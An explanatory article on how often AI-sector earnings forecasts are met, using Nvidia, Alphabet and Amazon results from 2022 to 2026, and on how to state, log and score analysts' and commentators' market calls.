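# How often AI-sector earnings forecasts are met, and how to judge an expert's market call

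## What analysts, companies and markets forecast

An earnings forecast estimates the profit a company will report for a coming quarter or year. Companies publish forecasts of their own earnings, analysts at banks and brokers publish forecasts for the companies they follow, and traders act on their own estimates. Many of these people also predict share prices. The two kinds of forecast often appear in the same research note, and readers easily mistake success at one for success at the other.

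Companies that sell chips and computing power for artificial intelligence attract many forecasts. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is a convenient example because it reports earnings every three months and detailed forecasts precede each report.

### One quarter at Nvidia

The cycle begins with guidance, a company's own forecast of its coming results. For the second quarter of its fiscal year 2027, which ended in the summer of 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue (total sales before costs) of $91.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, and assumed no sales of data-center processors to China. It also forecast a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, of 74.9%. It expected operating expenses, such as research and salaries, of about $8.5 billion, and tax for the year of between 16% and 18% of profit.

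An analyst can build most of a profit forecast from those few lines. Revenue of $91.0 billion at a 74.9% gross margin gives $68.2 billion of gross profit. Subtracting $8.5 billion of expenses leaves $59.7 billion of operating income, or about $49.5 billion after tax at 17%. Dividing that by Nvidia's roughly 24.3 billion shares gives implied earnings per share (EPS) of about $2.04. The company later reported $2.46. Higher sales explain about 14 cents of the difference. The other 28 cents came from items below the operating line, such as investment gains and tax, on which the guidance gave much less detail.

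That is one reason why companies usually report EPS twice. The GAAP figure follows standard US accounting rules, while the non-GAAP figure leaves out items that the company considers unrepresentative of its business. Non-GAAP profit is often, but not always, the higher of the two. Nvidia's non-GAAP EPS was higher in fiscal 2025, at $2.99 against $2.94 under GAAP, but lower in fiscal 2026, at $4.77 against $4.90. The fiscal 2026 adjustments added $6.9 billion to operating income but removed a larger sum of gains recorded below it on the income statement.

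A company chooses what to exclude from its non-GAAP figures and can change what it excludes. Nvidia began counting stock-based compensation, the part of staff pay that consists of shares, as a cost in its non-GAAP figures in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, having previously excluded it. Gerut (2026) reported that the change, disclosed in a few lines of the finance chief's commentary, surprised even some close observers. Anyone who scores forecasts by comparing an estimate made under the old definition with a result reported under the new one may record a miss caused only by the change in definition.

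In late August 2026, Nvidia released its second-quarter results and forecast third-quarter revenue of $108 billion, as Lilly reported in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). Sell-side analysts, who work at banks and brokers and publish forecasts and ratings for clients, then revised their own estimates. Data providers such as LSEG collect these estimates and compute the mean or median, called the consensus. The day before the third-quarter results, the consensus was $109.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia's $109.3 Billion Revenue Estimate Tops Forecast Midpoint* (2026). This was $1.3 billion above the midpoint of Nvidia's forecast but within its range of $105.84 billion to $110.16 billion.

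On November 17 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, with EPS of $2.70 under GAAP and $2.68 on the non-GAAP basis. The surprise is the reported figure minus the consensus, as a percentage of the consensus:

(115.8 − 109.3) / 109.3 = 5.9%

A positive surprise is called a beat and a negative one a miss. Nvidia beat the analysts' forecasts, and its revenue was more than $5 billion above the top of its own guidance range. Revenue had also exceeded the range a quarter earlier, when it was $96.2 billion and the top of the range was $92.8 billion. Two quarters are weak evidence of a pattern, but they are a reason to doubt that "plus or minus 2%" is a measured margin of error.

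Along with the results, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130.0 billion for the next quarter, this time plus or minus 3%. Analysts had expected $125.25 billion on average, according to the LSEG figures in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates in first report since Huang's exit* (2026), so even the bottom of the new range was above the consensus. Investors were reacting to both the results and the guidance. The shares stood at $160.29 before the market opened the next morning, against a previous close of $156.14, according to The Bull's *Nvidia Shares Catch A Bid, As Earnings Beat-and-Raise Clears First Hurdle* (2026). That is a rise of 2.7% (the article gives 3.11%, which does not match its two prices).

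Analysts issue two other forecasts with their profit estimates, a rating and a price target. A rating is a recommendation, typically to buy, hold or sell the shares. A price target is the share price the analyst expects, usually twelve months ahead. With the shares at $156.14, a target of $200 would imply a rise of 28% in a year.

### Three questions that people confuse

Whether a company will beat the next consensus, whether forecasts for several years ahead will come true, and whether the share price will rise are separate questions. A good answer to one can leave the others open, but a confident commentator may switch between them within a sentence, usually by using the word "strong".

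A company's share price can fall even when its earnings beat the consensus forecast, as an invented example of a chip company shows. Its shares trade at $150. The consensus for the quarter is EPS of $1.00, but the company has beaten consensus by about 8 cents every quarter for two years, so investors expect $1.08. They expect $5.00 for the following year, so at $150 they are paying 30 times those expected earnings.

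The company reports earnings of $1.05 a share, which beats the forecast by 5%, so anyone who predicted a beat was right. But investors had expected $1.08, and the managers mention that orders are slowing. Investors cut their estimate of next year's earnings from $5.00 to $4.60 a share. If they still pay 30 times those earnings, the share price falls from $150 to $138, and someone who bought at $150 because they expected a beat has lost 8%.

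The price already reflected an expected beat, so only the difference between the result and that expectation, along with any news about later years, could move it. The multiple can also change. If the estimate for next year had stayed at $5.00 but investors had grown nervous and paid only 27 times earnings, the shares would have dropped to $135 without any bad news about profits.

Nvidia beat revenue forecasts in November and gave guidance above the consensus. Yet *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that its shares had fallen more than 36% in the month before the report. In the last days of that month, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over revelations about his personal conduct. Someone who correctly predicted in mid-October that Nvidia would beat forecasts in November, and bought the shares for that reason,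 would have lost about a third of their money. After a 36% fall, shares must rise 56% to recover.

In November Nvidia raised its outlook for revenue growth in fiscal 2028 to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Three reported quarters plus the guidance for the fourth put fiscal 2027 revenue at about $424 billion, so the outlook implies about $740 billion the year after, more than three times the sales of fiscal 2026. No one can check that forecast before early 2028. A string of quarterly beats lends it only limited support, because each quarterly forecast covers about three months, for which the company already holds many of its orders, while the outlook for fiscal 2028 depends on spending that many customers have yet to decide on.

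Each of the three questions therefore needs its own evidence. The natural starting point is the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. Choosing those cases, known as the reference class, takes judgment. For Nvidia's next quarter, the reference class might be Nvidia's last twenty quarters or every large chipmaker's quarters over a decade, and the two may give different rates. If a forecaster states probabilities, one can also check calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance come true.

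### Who forecasts, and what they gain by it

Sell-side analysts are rarely paid for accuracy alone. Their employers give research to investment funds, which pay for it directly or through commissions on trades placed with the broker. A forecast that prompts clients to trade is worth more to the broker than one that confirms what they already hold. Analysts also depend on access to the companies they cover, and they risk losing it if they tell clients to sell. Since 2000 a US rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, has barred companies from giving favored analysts material news before the public, but managers still decide whose calls to return and which analysts may bring clients to meet them.

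Investment banking involves the largest sums. A bank that hopes to sell a company's new shares or advise on its next merger has little incentive to let its own analyst criticize the company. After the dot-com crash, US regulators and New York's attorney general accused banks of letting this interest corrupt their research. In April 2003, ten large firms settled for about $1.4 billion in total and agreed to separate research from investment banking. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay or which companies they covered, and analysts could no longer help pitch for banking work.

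In 2011, the accounting scholar Mark Bradshaw surveyed some four decades of research. Numerous studies find that conflicts of interest materially affect analysts' output, according to LeCompte's summary of the survey in *Survey of Research on Equity Analysts*. These conflicts include banking relationships, the wish to please management, the need to generate trades, and reluctance to change an opinion that important fund clients have relied on. Most of those four decades came before the 2003 settlement, so the survey is better evidence that the problem existed than that it is still as strong.

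The direction of the bias depends on how far ahead analysts forecast. Bradshaw found that earnings forecasts are too high on average, but that this does not seem to hold for short-term ones. This pattern fits analysts' incentives. Managers like high forecasts for distant years, which support the share price, and a modest forecast for the quarter they are about to report, which they can beat. An analyst who wants to stay on good terms with them has reason to supply both. But the pattern would look much the same if analysts were sincerely optimistic and corrected their forecasts as the date approached and they learned more. Accounting may also explain some of it. If analysts forecast profit before unusual charges and a researcher compares that with profit after them, the forecasts will look too high even if nobody was biased.

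A forecast can still be useful when the analyst has a conflict of interest. An analyst may be tempted to flatter a company to keep access to it, but that access gives the analyst information too. Bradshaw's survey also concludes that analysts predict earnings slightly better than time-series models, which extend a company's past figures by formula, and that some analysts are consistently more accurate than others.

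Company managers know more about the coming quarter than anyone outside the company, and they have the most obvious stake in how the results look. They own shares, and beating a forecast brings better headlines than missing it. Low guidance makes a beat easier. But guidance that is too low can push the shares down on the day it is issued, and investors learn to expect results above it, as the invented chip company's shareholders had done.

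Index strategists, who also work mostly at banks, forecast where a market index such as the S&P 500 will end the year. They compete for clients' attention, but a wrong forecast is easier to explain when all the other strategists were wrong too. This gives them a reason to make similar forecasts, so ten that agree may not be ten independent opinions.

Unlike all of these forecasters, traders lose money directly when their forecasts are wrong. Options are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, and their prices give an implied move, the size of the share-price change that traders expect over an event such as an earnings report. The implied move doesn't show whether traders expect a rise or a fall. Prediction markets trade contracts on a stated event. If a contract pays $1 when Nvidia beats the consensus and nothing otherwise, a price of 90 cents is roughly a 90% forecast that it will.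 The match is rough because some traders buy to insure against losses elsewhere, and because one stubborn bettor in a market with few participants can keep the price from reflecting anyone's considered estimate.

Accuracy is least closely tied to reward for commentators on television, in newsletters and on social media. They are rewarded for drawing an audience, and a bold call draws one on the day it is made, long before anybody can check it. LeCompte's site tracks how often such commentators are right. By November 20, 2026, it had graded 1,206 predictions that 42 market "gurus" had made since 2022, and 41% had proved right. Always predicting that stocks would rise would have scored 62%, and only one of the 42 ranked above that rule.

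## Stating a forecast so that it can be scored

Whoever grades a prediction first has to decide what would make it wrong, and most market commentary leaves that open. "Nvidia will crush earnings" could refer to revenue or to profit, and to a beat of any size. Suppose someone said it on November 16, 2026, the day before Nvidia's third-quarter report. A version that anyone could check might read:

> There is a 60% probability that Nvidia, in its press release of November 17, will report quarterly revenue at least 5% above $109.3 billion, the consensus that EconoTimes published on November 16.

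The new wording fixes the quantity, threshold, deadline and probability. It also includes the consensus figure, with its source and date, so nobody can swap in a different one later. The surprise was 5.9%, so the claim came true, though it would have failed with a threshold of 10%. If any beat counts as crushing, the forecaster risked little, because over the past ten years an average of 68% of S&P 500 companies beat the revenue consensus each quarter, according to data from the provider FactSet in Butters (2026), *Earnings Insight*.

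A profit forecast also needs to state its accounting basis. Nvidia's second-quarter EPS was $2.46 under GAAP but $2.22 on the non-GAAP basis, which left out investment gains. A forecast of "more than $2.30 a share" would have been right under GAAP but wrong on the non-GAAP basis. FactSet scored Nvidia on the non-GAAP figure because most of the analysts who send it estimates forecast Nvidia's profit that way (Butters 2026, *"Mag 7" Companies Reported Earnings Growth Above 100% Boosted by Investment Gains*).

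Commentators seldom give a probability. "Will" might mean 60% or 95%, so it is better for a grader to ask the forecaster for a number than to guess one. If the forecaster won't answer, the call can still count toward a hit rate (the share of calls that came true), but it can't be used to test calibration.

"The AI bubble will burst" is harder to rewrite, because people disagree about what counts as a burst. Someone who means a fall in share prices could predict that, by the end of 2027, the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which follows 30 large US-listed chip companies, will have closed at least 40% below its highest close of 2026. If they mean a fall in investment, they could predict that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta will together report less capital spending for 2027 than for 2026.

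Stock prices and capital spending can move in opposite directions, as they did in the autumn of 2026. Technology stocks had their worst day since 2020 on November 5, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). Yet Amazon had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to $220 billion, from $128 billion the year before, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). One strategist told MarketWatch that markets were pricing in a rising risk of a "sudden stop" in AI construction. The price version of the forecast could come true just because investors feared a stop, whereas the spending version would test whether one happened.

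A grader can score the fall in either version, but the fall would not establish that there had been a bubble. Shares can fall by 40% because business got worse, even if the earlier price was reasonable.

### Alphabet and Amazon in the second quarter of 2026

The forecast "Alphabet will beat the consensus for second-quarter EPS" had two defensible verdicts. On July 22 Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported EPS of $9.11, which was 216% above the FactSet consensus of $2.88.

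Most of the profit came from investment gains rather than advertising or cloud computing. Alphabet owns stakes in the AI developer Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX, and under GAAP, increases in the value of such stakes count as profit even if Alphabet sells nothing. Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $965 billion in the quarter, and SpaceX went public in June at $1.77 trillion (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*). Alphabet booked $99 billion of gains on its investments, which came to $77.1 billion after tax, or $6.26 a share. Without those gains, EPS was $2.85, which missed the consensus by three cents, or 1%, instead of beating it by 216%.

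FactSet counted the gains because it scores each company on the accounting basis used by most analysts covering it. Butters (2026) explained in *Alphabet Drives S&P 500 Earnings Growth to Highest Level Since 2021* that most analysts submit GAAP estimates for Alphabet, which has historically reported only GAAP EPS. After the results, the vast majority of them also compared their forecasts with $9.11. The rule is consistent and spares FactSet from judging case by case which profits to count. But estimates averaging $2.88 can have included little or none of the gain, whatever basis the analysts named, so FactSet was comparing a total that included the gain with forecasts that mostly or entirely left it out.

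A careful forecaster could have foreseen the problem. In the first quarter, Alphabet and Amazon had already recorded $53 billion in combined gains on their Anthropic stakes. Dhillon (2026) pointed out in *Magnificent-7 Earnings Preview (26Q2)*, first published on the day Alphabet reported, that S&P 500 earnings would have grown 22.3% rather than 29.4% without those gains. By then, anyone who had read about SpaceX's listing could have confidently predicted a GAAP beat without having an opinion about Google.

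Press reports differed on whether Alphabet's earnings beat expectations. *Alphabet* (2026), an automated Associated Press story, compared $9.11 with an average estimate of $2.88 and reported that the results had topped expectations. *Google firm Alphabet tests investor nerves* (2026), from the British investment platform interactive investor, compared $2.85 with an estimate of $2.89 and reported a miss.

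For a forecaster whose argument was about demand for AI, $2.85 is a fairer test than $9.11, and a narrower measure, such as cloud revenue, may be fairer still. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue was 10.0% above consensus and Alphabet's total revenue 2.2% above, while operating income was roughly in line and the operating margin fell short. A forecaster who expected strong cloud sales to lift the whole company's profit above forecasts was therefore right about the sales but wrong about the profit, a difference that $9.11 doesn't show.

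Eight days later, Amazon reported EPS of $5.75 against a consensus of $1.82, a surprise of 216%. FactSet applied the same rule, and Butters (2026), in *Amazon Drives S&P 500 Earnings Growth for Q2 Above 45%*, put the company's other income at $53.4 billion before tax, mainly from Anthropic. If Amazon's tax rate on that gain matched Alphabet's, about 22%, and it had about 10.95 billion shares, the gain added roughly $3.80 a share. EPS without it would be about $1.95, still some 7% above the consensus. Including such gains therefore probably determines whether Alphabet beat its consensus, but affects only the size of Amazon's beat.

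Alphabet and Amazon also distorted the figures for the whole market. The aggregate surprise compares the total earnings of all companies that have reported with the total that analysts expected. *S&P 500 Earnings Season Update* (Butters, 2026) reports that on August 7 it was 29.2% for the S&P 500, the highest since FactSet began tracking it in 2008, but 10.9% without those two companies. The share of companies that beat the consensus was 86%, and rescoring Alphabet as a miss would have lowered it by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A forecast of how many companies will beat the consensus is therefore much less sensitive to one odd result than a forecast of how large the beats will be.

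The aggregate surprise also changed as more companies reported. FactSet put it at 39.3% on July 24, when only 27% of companies had published results, and at 26.5% on August 28. A prediction that it would exceed 30% was therefore right on the first date and wrong on the second, so it needed to state when the result would be checked as well as when the forecast was made.

One-off items can also turn a beat into a miss. A one-time tax charge of $15.93 billion reduced Meta's EPS for the third quarter of 2025 to $1.05, which FactSet recorded against a consensus of $6.72. Meta calculated that its EPS would have been $7.25 without the charge.

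### When providers disagree

Data providers use different sets of analysts and treat their estimates differently, so there is no single consensus. On the day of Alphabet's report, *Alphabet earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) gave a consensus of $3.32 from Visible Alpha, a service of S&P Global. That is 15% above FactSet's $2.88 for the same quarter. Otto doesn't state the accounting basis, so part of the gap may come from how analysts treated investment gains.

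| Alphabet's EPS | Consensus | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| $9.11, with gains | $2.88 (FactSet) | +216% |
| $9.11, with gains | $3.32 (Visible Alpha) | +174% |
| $2.85, without gains | $2.88 (FactSet) | −1% |
| $2.85, without gains | $3.32 (Visible Alpha) | −14% |

Switching consensus providers turns a beat into a miss only when the result lies between the two providers' figures. Alphabet's result did not lie between them on either basis. If Alphabet had reported $3.00, it would have beaten FactSet's consensus by 4% and missed Visible Alpha's by 10%.

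Most gaps are smaller than that. The average from Zacks, the provider that the Associated Press used, was $2.88, the same as FactSet's, and interactive investor's figure was a cent higher. A cent still matters when results are close to the forecast. Of the S&P 500 companies that had reported by July 24, 3% had matched FactSet's consensus exactly, so a log needs a rule for ties. The simplest rule is not to count a tie as a beat.

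The date on which the consensus is read, like the choice of provider, can change whether a result counts as a beat or a miss. Visible Alpha's consensus for Alphabet was $3.43 before analysts grew more cautious about cloud margins and lowered their estimates. A result of $3.38 would have missed the old figure and beaten the new one. A call that a company will beat is usually scored against the last consensus before the report. But a call made months ahead that analysts are too pessimistic should be scored against the consensus on the day it was made, because analysts may later agree and raise their estimates.

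Providers' counts of beats differ too. *This Week in Earnings 26Q2* (Dhillon, 2026) reports that, by LSEG's count, 84.8% of the 453 S&P 500 companies that had reported by August 14 beat expectations. FactSet's figure a week earlier was 86%. The historical averages are further apart, at 67% for LSEG's long-term average and 76% for FactSet's last ten years, partly because they cover different periods. Comparing one provider's latest season with the other's average would make the season look more or less unusual than it was.

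### Logging calls before the outcome

After July 22, a forecaster who had said only that Alphabet would "beat" could cite the Associated Press, and one who had said it would "disappoint" could cite interactive investor. Only a record made beforehand, stating the basis for scoring the forecast, prevents both from claiming success. Memory is a poor substitute for that record. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. For events they believed had happened, most students later remembered giving higher chances than they had. The record also has to include every call, because people who write up their calls afterwards tend to choose the good ones.

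Each entry should name the document that will settle it, preferably the company's own first release, because news reports can be wrong. In July 2025 an automated story, Associated Press' *Alphabet* (2025), gave Alphabet's second-quarter EPS as $5.12, against an average estimate of $2.15. FXStreet's *Alphabet (GOOGL) surpasses Q2 earnings and revenue estimates (revised)* (2025) reported the correct figure, $2.31. The $5.12 was the sum of EPS for the first two quarters, $2.81 and $2.31. A grader who relied on the first story would have recorded a surprise of 138% instead of 7%.

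For a share price, the entry also has to specify whether the price only needs to touch a level once or whether only the final day counts. Prediction markets set out such details in the rules of each contract.

When forecasters change their minds, the old entry should stay and the new one should get its own date and probability. Suppose someone gives Nvidia a 55% chance of a 5% revenue beat in September, then raises it to 85% the day before the report, with two more months of news to go on. If the second forecast replaces the first, the record will contain only the late call, although a client who acted in September had only the earlier one. One remedy is to decide in advance which forecasts count, for instance those standing thirty days and one day before each report, and to score the two groups separately. Two correct forecasts about the same report still count as predicting only one event.

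A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. "If Alphabet raises its spending plans in July, its shares will fall" could be scored once the company raised its 2026 spending forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. The shares fell 7% in trading after the results. If Alphabet had left its plans unchanged, the forecast should have been recorded as void, neither a hit nor a miss. A forecaster who attaches unlikely conditions to every call will rarely be scored, so it helps to log a probability for each condition as well. Conditions added after the outcome don't count. Some investors blamed November's fall in technology shares on the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections. A commentator who had predicted a rise, and later said the call assumed a different election result, was wrong unless that assumption was already in the log.

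Calls with no deadline are the easiest to defend. Suppose someone warned in June 2026 that Amazon's profits would disappoint. In July Amazon beat the consensus on FactSet's basis, so the warning was wrong if it was about the next report. But in October Amazon reported $1.89 a share against an expected $1.97, a miss of 4%, and the warning appeared to have come true. Time alone makes many such calls likely to succeed. For example, an event with a 10% chance each year, independent of the years before, has a 65% chance of happening at least once in ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

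When a forecast has no deadline, it is fair to ask the forecaster for one. If the forecaster doesn't give one, the grader can set a deadline, such as twelve months, label it as the grader's own, and report those calls separately. Or the grader can list the call as unscorable and publish the number of such calls next to the hit rate. Nine hits in ten scorable calls are much less impressive if the same person also made forty unscorable ones.

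## Estimating whether a company will beat the next quarter's forecast

Over the past five years, an average of 78% of S&P 500 companies beat the EPS consensus each quarter. Someone who knew nothing about chips and always predicted a beat would have been right about that often, so a confident prediction that Nvidia will beat the consensus in its next report deserves credit only for what it adds to that rate.

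### How often companies beat, and by how much

The rate varies from season to season. For the third quarter of 2025 it was 83%, according to Butters. For the fourth it was 74% in mid-February, when about three-quarters of companies had reported. It then rose to 84% for the first quarter of 2026 and 87% for the second. For the third quarter of 2026, MarketWatch gave 84%, with 88% of companies counted. Given those five seasons, 80% is a sensible round estimate for a large company when no other information is available.

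The size of the beats has varied much more. In the third quarter of 2026, companies earned 2.7% more in aggregate than analysts expected, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%. That was the smallest margin since the fourth quarter of 2022. Butters (2023), in *S&P 500 Companies Are Reporting Smaller EPS Surprises for 7th Straight Quarter*, put that quarter's margin at 1.3% after most companies had reported.

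Comparing the autumn of 2026 with the twenty-quarter average of 7.5% makes it look weaker than it was, because two very high quarters raised that average. In the first quarter of 2026, earnings were 18.2% above estimates, according to Butters (2026), in *Market Is Punishing Negative EPS Surprises More Than Average for Q1*. In the second, Alphabet's and Amazon's investment gains helped to lift the figure to 26.5%. The other eighteen quarters average about 6%.

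A large share of companies can beat their forecasts even when the aggregate surprise is small. For example, if 84 of 100 equal-sized companies beat by 4% and the other 16 miss by 4%, their combined earnings are 2.7% above the forecasts. Strategists at Citigroup, quoted in MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026), called the smaller surprises a "new normal" and expected the large ones of the past year not to return. Even if they are right, most companies may keep beating their forecasts.

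Companies beat revenue forecasts less often than EPS forecasts. The ten-year average for revenue is 68%, though the rate reached 76% in the third quarter of 2025 and 77% in the second quarter of 2026. Of the roughly one quarter of companies that had reported by October 23, 2026, 83% had beaten their EPS forecasts but only 66% had beaten their revenue forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026). Managers have more ways to raise EPS than sales in the last weeks of a quarter. They can delay hiring or buy back shares, and they decide which costs to leave out of non-GAAP EPS.

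In recent seasons, technology companies have beaten both EPS and revenue forecasts more often than the index as a whole, with roughly nine in ten beating on EPS. In the third quarter of 2026, chipmakers again produced some of the largest positive surprises. An 80% starting estimate is therefore a little low for a large chipmaker's EPS. For its revenue, 80% is a reasonable compromise between the index's 68% and the sector's higher rate.

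### Why most companies beat

Companies influence the forecasts they are measured against. If managers expect revenue of $10.3 billion but publish guidance of $10 billion, analysts may forecast $10.1 billion. The company can then beat that forecast without doing better than its managers expected.

FactSet calls guidance positive if its midpoint is above the previous day's consensus, and negative if it is below. Only 41% of companies' quarterly EPS forecasts have been positive over the past five years, according to Butters, so most guidance has given analysts a reason to lower their estimates. Only a minority of companies publish these forecasts, and 111 companies in the index did so for the third quarter of 2026.

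Analysts usually lower their estimates during a quarter. The average cut was 2.2% over the past five years, 2.5% over ten, 3.2% over fifteen and 4.2% over twenty. The twenty-year figure includes the 2008 financial crisis, when analysts had good reason to cut.

The "walk-down" is accounting researchers' term for the gradual lowering of estimates to a level that the company can beat. Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki studied it in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004). They sorted individual analysts' forecasts of annual earnings from 1984 to 2001 by how many months remained until the company reported, compared each with the result, and divided the error by the share price. On average, early forecasts were too high and the last ones slightly too low.

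Analysts' final forecasts are, on average, below the result, whereas correcting honest optimism alone should bring them close to it. The three researchers therefore looked at who stood to gain, and found the walk-down most pronounced at companies that issued new shares after the announcement or whose managers sold their own shares. Those sellers benefit if a beat raises the price just before they sell.

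The link doesn't prove that managers talked forecasts down in order to sell, since some may have sold only because the beat had raised the price. But honest learning by analysts explains the link less easily than it explains the falling forecasts alone, because there is no obvious reason why analysts' mistakes would be related to managers' later trades.

In recent years, analysts' forecast cuts during the quarter have been too small to explain how far companies' combined profits beat the forecasts. Suppose analysts begin a quarter expecting $100 of profit and cut that by the average 2.2%, to $97.80. If profit beats the lower forecast by 7.5%, it comes to about $105.10, which is also above the original forecast. The cuts matter more for the many companies that report earnings within a cent or two of the consensus, because a small cut can turn a miss into a beat.

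Accounting choices matter most in the same narrow range. *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (1999), by François Degeorge, Jayendu Patel and Richard Zeckhauser, examined quarterly results of more than 5,000 US companies from 1974 to 1996. It counted how many results fell at each distance, in cents per share, from three thresholds: zero profit, the profit of the same quarter a year earlier, and the analysts' forecast. Too few results fell just below each threshold and too many fell at or just above it, whereas the counts should change smoothly from one cent to the next if nobody adjusted earnings.

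They attribute this to managers who are about to fall a cent short and raise reported profit to make up the difference, for example by setting aside less for unpaid bills or shipping an order before the quarter ends. The threshold of zero profit had the strongest effect. Companies that had only just cleared a threshold also appeared to do worse afterward than comparable companies, as one would expect if they had moved profit from later quarters.

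Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 that a jump in such counts is not by itself evidence of manipulation. It can also result from how researchers scale earnings, which companies they leave out, or systematic optimism and pessimism among analysts. The counts also can't show which companies adjusted their results.

Small adjustments of this kind are almost irrelevant to whether Nvidia beats a forecast. With about 24.2 billion shares, one extra cent of EPS requires $242 million of after-tax profit. In November 2026 Nvidia beat an EPS consensus of $2.47 by 21 cents, or about $5 billion, which is more than any routine adjustment to estimated costs produces.

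The walk-down largely disappeared in 2026. Analysts were still lowering their first-quarter estimates in January and February, but in the spring FactSet reported the largest increases in quarterly estimates in five years. Third-quarter estimates also rose, by 1.3% between June 30 and early September, and in November analysts were raising their fourth-quarter estimates.

Technology contributed most of the third-quarter dollar increase in the index's expected profit. The sector's expected profit rose by 3.6%, from $246.5 billion to $255.4 billion, while the total for the whole index rose by $11.7 billion. Estimates rose for 58 of the sector's 73 companies, including Nvidia, whose estimate went from $2.35 to $2.47 a share. Of the 70 companies in the index that issued positive guidance, 44 were in technology.

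In the second quarter, 87% of companies beat their forecasts, and 84% did in the third, even though rising estimates should make beats rarer. Analysts seem to have raised their forecasts too slowly, which is a different error from the walk-down and could end sooner. Analysts who have underestimated chip sales for a year may eventually overcorrect, and the first sign would be a season of smaller beats, like autumn 2026.

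### Nvidia's record since 2022

The table shows the midpoint of Nvidia's revenue guidance, the consensus forecast before the report, and the actual revenue, all in billions of dollars. Guidance and results come from the company's releases, including NVIDIA (2023) and NVIDIA (2025). Most of the consensus figures are averages from LSEG (called Refinitiv until 2023), as quoted in news reports at the time.

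| Report | Guidance | Consensus | Result | Against guidance | Against consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 8.10 | 8.1 | 8.29 | +2.3% | +2.3% |
| Aug 2022 | 8.10 | 8.1 (before warning) | 6.70 | −17.3% | −17% |
| Nov 2022 | 5.90 | 5.77 | 5.93 | +0.5% | +2.8% |
| Feb 2023 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.05 | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| May 2023 | 6.50 | 6.52 | 7.19 | +10.6% | +10.3% |
| Aug 2023 | 11.00 | 11.22 | 13.51 | +22.8% | +20.4% |
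| Nov 2023 | 16.00 | 16.18 | 18.12 | +13.3% | +12.0% |
| Feb 2024 | 20.00 | 20.62 | 22.10 | +10.5% | +7.2% |
| May 2024 | 24.0 | 24.65 | 26.04 | +8.5% | +5.6% |
| Aug 2024 | 28.0 | 28.70 | 30.04 | +7.3% | +4.7% |
| Nov 2024 | 32.5 | 33.16 | 35.08 | +7.9% | +5.8% |
| Feb 2025 | 37.5 | 38.05 | 39.33 | +4.9% | +3.4% |
| May 2025 | 43.0 | 43.31 | 44.06 | +2.5% | +1.7% |
| Aug 2025 | 45.0 | 46.06 | 46.74 | +3.9% | +1.5% |
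| Nov 2025 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | +5.6% | +3.6% |
| Feb 2026 | 65.0 | about 65 | 68.1 | +4.8% | about +5% |
| May 2026 | 78.0 | – | about 82 | about +5% | beat |
| Aug 2026 | 91.0 | – | 96.2 | +5.7% | beat |
| Nov 2026 | 108.0 | 109.3 | 115.8 | +7.2% | +5.9% |

The February 2026 consensus is derived from Nguyen's *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat*, which put revenue about $3 billion above estimates. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026) is the source for May and August 2026 and counts both quarters as beats.

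Nvidia gave each of these forecasts a range of plus or minus 2%, but the result fell within that range in only two of the 19 quarters. It was above the range in 16 quarters, including the last 15, and far below it in one. The range therefore doesn't indicate how far results will be from the midpoint.

Analysts have partly allowed for this. Since August 2023 their consensus has usually been 1% to 3% above the guidance midpoint. Nvidia still beat the consensus every time, but sometimes narrowly. The margin was less than 2% in February 2023 (only $50 million), May 2025 and August 2025.

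In August 2022 NVIDIA fell short of its revenue guidance by far more than its stated margin. The guidance of $8.10 billion already allowed for a loss of about $500 million from the war in Ukraine and lockdowns in China (May release, reproduced by TechPowerUp, 2022). The shortfall came from weak demand for gaming chips. On August 8 NVIDIA (2022) warned that revenue would be $6.70 billion, with gaming revenue down 44% from the previous quarter and data-center revenue up 1%. Non-GAAP EPS fell to $0.51 from $1.36.

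In an earlier warning of about the same size, in January 2019, Nvidia cut its revenue forecast for the quarter by 19%, from $2.70 billion to $2.20 billion. It blamed weak demand for gaming chips, especially in China, and data-center customers who had put off purchases. Analysts lowered their estimates to match, and two weeks later the company reported $2.21 billion, which beat the new consensus. A grader who used only that last consensus would have recorded a success, even though it was one of Nvidia's worst quarters of the decade.

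Gaming is now too small to cause a shortfall like the one behind Nvidia's 2022 warning. Data centers supplied $107.6 billion of the $115.8 billion in November 2026, or 93%. Nvidia is therefore more exposed to a few large customers, who could all slow their spending at once.

Nvidia's streak of beating forecasts is one quarter longer for revenue than for EPS, because in November 2022 it beat on revenue but missed on EPS after writing down unsold inventory. Before the November 2025 report, Webull's *Nvidia Q3 Preview* counted 12 straight beats on revenue and 11 on EPS. Nvidia has beaten both forecasts in all five reports since that preview, bringing the totals to 17 and 16.

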